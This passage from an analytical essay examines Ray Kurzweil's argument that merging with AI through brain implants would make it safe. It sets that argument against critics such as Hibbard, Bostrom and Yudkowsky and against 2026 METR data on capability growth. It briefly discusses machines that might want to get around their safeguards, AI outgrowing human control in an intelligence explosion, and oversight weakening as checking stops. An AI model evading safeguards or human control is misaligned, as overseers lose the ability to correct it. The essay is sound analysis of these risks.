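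Baum's view falls between theirs. He calls Kurzweil's overall tone "dangerously optimistic" because it gives "the false impression that all is well". He disclosed that he knew Barrat, who had sent him a free advance copy in the hope of a review, and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, which the book discusses at length. All three men therefore had ties to MIRI, so their verdicts are not independent.

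Baum's criticism is still useful because he doesn't share Barrat's confidence that AI will end badly. "I'm not so sure," he writes. He argues that the stakes are so high that even a small chance of disaster deserves serious attention, and he thinks the chance is not small. If he is right, a reassuring tone can be a mistake even when a good outcome is more likely than not.

Joy also described the disagreement as one of degree. In an endorsement on Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, he calls the book optimistic and says his views differ from Kurzweil's "on the balance of promise and peril". Joy had argued with Kurzweil in public for five years, so he probably would not have recommended a book that he thought hid the dangers, even though endorsements are advertising and he was being polite to a friend.

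### Whether the comfort is justified

Kurzweil usually bases his optimism on history. He told Fortune that fire kept people warm but also burned down their houses, and that human life has clearly improved overall. He also said people tend to think things are getting worse partly because evolution made them sensitive to bad news. In a 2024 TIME profile, he said that we haven't met any risk that would "doom humanity", and that the rewards of technology far outweigh its dangers.

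This history is good evidence about technologies whose failures leave survivors, who can learn from them, as people did when they built better houses after fires. But it tells us little about a danger that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to look back on such a disaster. Kurzweil acknowledges in chapter 8 that trial and error won't do for existential risks.

His better example is nuclear war, where a single failure might have been final. In the 2024 excerpt, Kurzweil recalls that most people around him in his childhood thought such a war almost inevitable, and he credits humanity's "wisdom" for avoiding it. But in chapter 8 of his book, he writes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 percent, and that the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier put the likelihood of nuclear war at close to 100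 percent. If Kennedy was anywhere near right, humanity avoided war partly by luck, and surviving one such crisis is no strong reason to expect to survive the next.

Kurzweil also holds AI to a different standard than genetics and nanotechnology. Hibbard observes that Kurzweil admits defenses for those two will be very difficult but insists that people build them anyway. Hibbard thought the same logic applied to AI. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted machines that have no wish to get around their safeguards, and he would then use them to detect and eliminate any that do. The obvious weakness is that the obedient machines would have to stay ahead of the others. But Hibbard at least proposed a research program, whereas Kurzweil gave up on technical solutions in one sentence.

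Kurzweil's conclusion is therefore more comforting than his historical arguments justify. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. In the 2024 excerpt, he repeats that AI will reflect our values because in an important sense it will "be us". If that is true, much of his calm makes sense, and his short treatment of hostile AI is easier to excuse.

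## Would merging with AI make it safe?

Kurzweil predicts that AI will be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains", first as nanobots in the bloodstream and later as most of what people think with. He argues that such an AI wouldn't be a rival, because it wouldn't be a separate machine. Its goals would be those of the people it belonged to, so it "will reflect our values because it will be us". The science writer Adam Becker, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever* (2025), notes that Kurzweil sees merger as the next step in a trend that runs from fire and the wheel to pacemakers and phones.

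Kurzweil leaves some of the argument's premises unstated. People would have to merge with AI before it became superintelligent, or at the same time. The human part would have to stay in charge. And the people who merged would need good enough values to be safe with that much power.

### Whether merger would come in time

Kurzweil's own dates leave up to 16 years in which a machine could match or outdo people who had not fully merged with it. In the 2024 Science Friday interview, he kept his prediction of 2029 for AI that can do anything a human can, though he thought it would probably come sooner. He also kept his prediction of 2045 for the Singularity, when he expects people to think partly in the cloud.

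The gap is at most sixteen years, because Kurzweil expects merger to be gradual. In the questions and answers on his 2005 book, he says that the nonbiological part of our intelligence will predominate "as we get to the 2030s". If that happened in 2035, the gap would be six years. But he also says there that machine intelligence will "soar past" human intelligence once it reaches the same level, so even six years could be too long.

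Recent measurements give some idea of how much AI can change in that time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, which is a large change even though the trend should not be extrapolated over 16 years.

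The 27-hour estimate is much less certain than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but one plausible kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time matters more here because the question is whether merging with AI can keep up with its progress.

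### The state of brain implants

The closest thing to merging with AI today is a brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain and sends them to a computer. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. In January 2024, a surgeon and a robot placed its first implant in Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg".

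A year later the company had three users and planned 20 to 30 more implants in 2025, according to Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025), but it completed 16. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, an enthusiast's tally, counts 19 in total at the end of 2025, against the 38 that Neuralink had once projected to investors. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 21 in January 2026, and Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* reports the 26th that June. In March 2026, BCI Intel, a website that follows the industry, counted about 100 people worldwide with similar experimental implants.

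Kurzweil would probably say that small numbers are normal early in an exponential trend. Neuralink's total number of patients grew sevenfold between January 2025 and January 2026, and at that pace it would pass a billion in the mid-2030s, about when he expects merger to be well under way. At the slower pace of the following five months, it would take until about 2060. Neither projection is reliable with so few patients. Each new user also needs brain surgery. When Musk announced "high-volume" production, the chief executive of a competitor told The Debrief that she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands.

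Brain implants have become faster. Tesla North reports that a user called Nick passed 10 bits per second within a week, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. It also reports that other users type 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, the speed of conversation. Live in the Future's *Five Companies Are Racing to Wire the Human Brain. Here's Who's Winning* reports that a rival, Paradromics, has demonstrated 200 bits per second, about five times the rate of speech.

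These are real benefits for people who can't move or speak. But for a healthy person the Neuralink implant is still roughly a replacement for a mouse. It also only reads intended movements from the brain, whereas Kurzweil wants information sent in. He told Science Friday that he wants thoughts from the cloud to "just appear in our brain". Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would send signals into the brain, initially at a resolution like that of early Atari games.

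Kurzweil also predicted a different route from implants. He expected nanobots to enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s. If nanobots arrived suddenly, Neuralink's patient numbers would be irrelevant. At the end of 2026, however, AI is close to his schedule while nanobots are far behind. This is the worst order for his argument, because advanced AI could arrive before people can merge with it.

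### Bostrom's doubts about keeping up

Nick Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain implants would produce superintelligence any time soon. He pointed to surgical risks such as infection and bleeding, and thought healthy people could get most of the same benefits from devices outside the skull. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain has a lot of specialized tissue for interpreting them. The slow step is making sense of information, so a faster connection would help little unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that do this.

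That would mean upgrading most of the brain. Bostrom concluded that the device would then be a complete artificial intelligence, and anyone who could build one could run it on an ordinary computer without surgery. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil because it suggests that the AI needed for a full merger would exist before the merger.

Supporters of implants reply that the bottleneck is output. Social Capital, an investment firm, estimates that the brain takes in about a billion bits per second but can act on and express only about 10. An implant that raised the second figure would let people direct AI much faster than they can by typing. But the firm counts thinking among the activities limited to 10 bits per second. If people think that slowly, a faster connection won't speed up their thinking, and they will still be the slow part of any system that combines them with a machine.

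### Whether the human part would stay in control

In Kurzweil's forecast, the human part of a merged intelligence becomes very small. He assumes that nonbiological intelligence doubles in capability every year while biological intelligence stays fixed. If the two were equal in 2030, biological intelligence would make up about one part in 33,000 of the total by 2045.

A driver can control a truck far stronger than he is because the truck has no plans of its own. A component much more intelligent than its owner will keep taking direction only if someone designs it to. That is the problem of friendly AI, which merging was supposed to make less pressing. And if Kurzweil is right that no technical safeguard can hold a greater intelligence, it is hard to see how a brain could control implants more intelligent than itself.

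Kurzweil could answer that a person who merged with AI gradually would grow into the larger mind, as a child grows into an adult, and bring his or her values along, rather than remain the owner of a separate device. This is the most attractive version of the argument, and it might be true of a mind that developed out of one person's memories and habits. It is much less convincing if the added part is a commercial AI that a company trained separately and can update at any time.

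Merging with AI also wouldn't make unmerged machines any safer. Kurzweil calculates that connections between neurons work at least a million times more slowly than electronics, so an AI that has to wait for a human brain is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. In chess, teams of people and computers could beat computers playing alone for some years after Deep Blue, but today's best programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. Militaries and companies in a race would have the same reason to leave humans out.

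### "But which of us?"

Hibbard's objections apply even if merger comes in time and people stay in control. He answered Kurzweil's "it will be us" by asking "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to merge first, and everyone else later "if they allow it". He also pointed out that people build and control nuclear weapons, so by Kurzweil's reasoning those weapons reflect our values and need no regulation either.

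Hibbard thought unregulated AI would extend existing military and economic competition, whether it improved human brains or merely served its owners. He expected the differences in intelligence between people to become greater than those between people and their pets, while people kept all their competitive instincts. He thought people would then respect one another according to intelligence, much as they now treat pets. He wanted the public to hear about this and choose before it happened. He also wanted democratic countries to regulate AI collectively and try to extend the rules internationally, as they do with other dangerous technologies.

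Kurzweil replies to a similar worry in his questions and answers, arguing that information technology halves in price every year, so a product that only the rich can afford soon becomes cheap and works better by then. AIDS drugs once cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year, but by 2005 effective ones cost about a hundred dollars in poor countries. He put the lag between rich and poor at a decade and expected it to shrink to two or three years by about 2025.

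This is a reasonable answer about phones and medicines. Even for merger, if capability doubled annually, a lag of two or three years would put the first users only four to eight times ahead, far less than the gap between people and pets. But early buyers of mobile phones couldn't use them to stop others from getting one. The first people with superhuman intelligence could perhaps stop others from getting it, whatever the price. Kurzweil also mentions that 50 million people died in the Second World War, as evidence that technology kept advancing through it. Those deaths are also a reason to doubt that an AI with human values would be safe. Hibbard's regulation could limit who gets such power, though regulation alone wouldn't give regulators a way to control an AI more intelligent than they are.

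### Steady progress or an explosion

Merging with AI is much more plausible if AI improves steadily, because people would have time to adopt each year's somewhat better systems, find their faults and connect themselves more closely to them. In an intelligence explosion like the one Barrat fears, a machine could go from human level to far beyond it in days, which is too little time to complete a clinical trial of a new implant.

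In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that Kurzweil simply assumed technology would progress along a smooth curve. He had heard Kurzweil predict superhuman AI for 2029 but give 2040 as the earliest date at which the Singularity would start to "tear the fabric of human understanding", and he found the 11-year delay bizarre. When he asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology, Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was "the ordinary progress of technology", with superintelligence as one more product of it.

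Yudkowsky's description comes from his recollection of conversations with someone he disagreed with, and it fits Kurzweil's later work less well. By 2005 Kurzweil was writing that machine intelligence would redesign itself in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced people could no longer follow. He accepted this mechanism for an intelligence explosion, yet he kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, 16 years apart. Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil had no interest in influencing how the Singularity turned out, because admitting that it could go wrong would weaken his claim that it was inevitable and good. That may help explain why Kurzweil gave precautions so little space.

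The historian Michael Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that Kurzweil's curve of accelerating progress leads to absurd results. Kurzweil says that the world would match the progress of the 20th century in 14 years from 2000, and then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the interval and finds that after about 27 years, a century of change would take eight hours. But in Kurzweil's stated model, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the third interval is about four and a half years, not three and a half. A 20th century's worth of change would still take nearly three years in 2027 and about ten months in 2045. People might be able to keep up with that pace, but drug regulators probably wouldn't.

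The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR's time horizons have kept to an exponential trend, as Kurzweil would expect. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses OpenAI data on a basic measure of how badly the company's models predict unseen code. That measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This shows that progress can change speed abruptly, although a change at one company isn't an intelligence explosion.

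There are also signs that AI is speeding up its own development, which Yudkowsky had asked Kurzweil about. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

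Naam (2026) offers opposing evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If real work is that much harder than the tests, people have more time to adapt than the 3.6-month doubling time suggests.

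### What would count as evidence

The best argument for Kurzweil's view is that a loose merger has already begun. AI reached the public through a series of products, each a little more capable than the last, and people used and complained about each one before the next came. Many now rely on AI to write, remember and plan. Kurzweil told Science Friday that when he asks audiences who has a phone with them, everybody raises a hand, and that 20 years earlier people wouldn't have expected to carry one. He thinks a wireless link from the brain to the cloud will come to seem just as ordinary.

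But relying on a system is different from controlling it. Someone who can't work without an AI has less power to refuse it, and the company that runs it can change its behavior overnight. Mass use is therefore much stronger evidence for Kurzweil's claim that people will accept merger than for his claim that merger will protect them.

Kurzweil's case would be stronger if a healthy person with an implant, working with an AI, did better than the same AI alone and could still overrule it as it improved. Barrat's would be stronger if AI systems did better once people stopped checking their work, especially if companies responded by no longer checking it. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations in METR's tests of judgment, METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful, so human partners still had something to contribute. It also reports that METR rated models "clearly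 below the bar" on this kind of task a year ago and now rates newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above" it.
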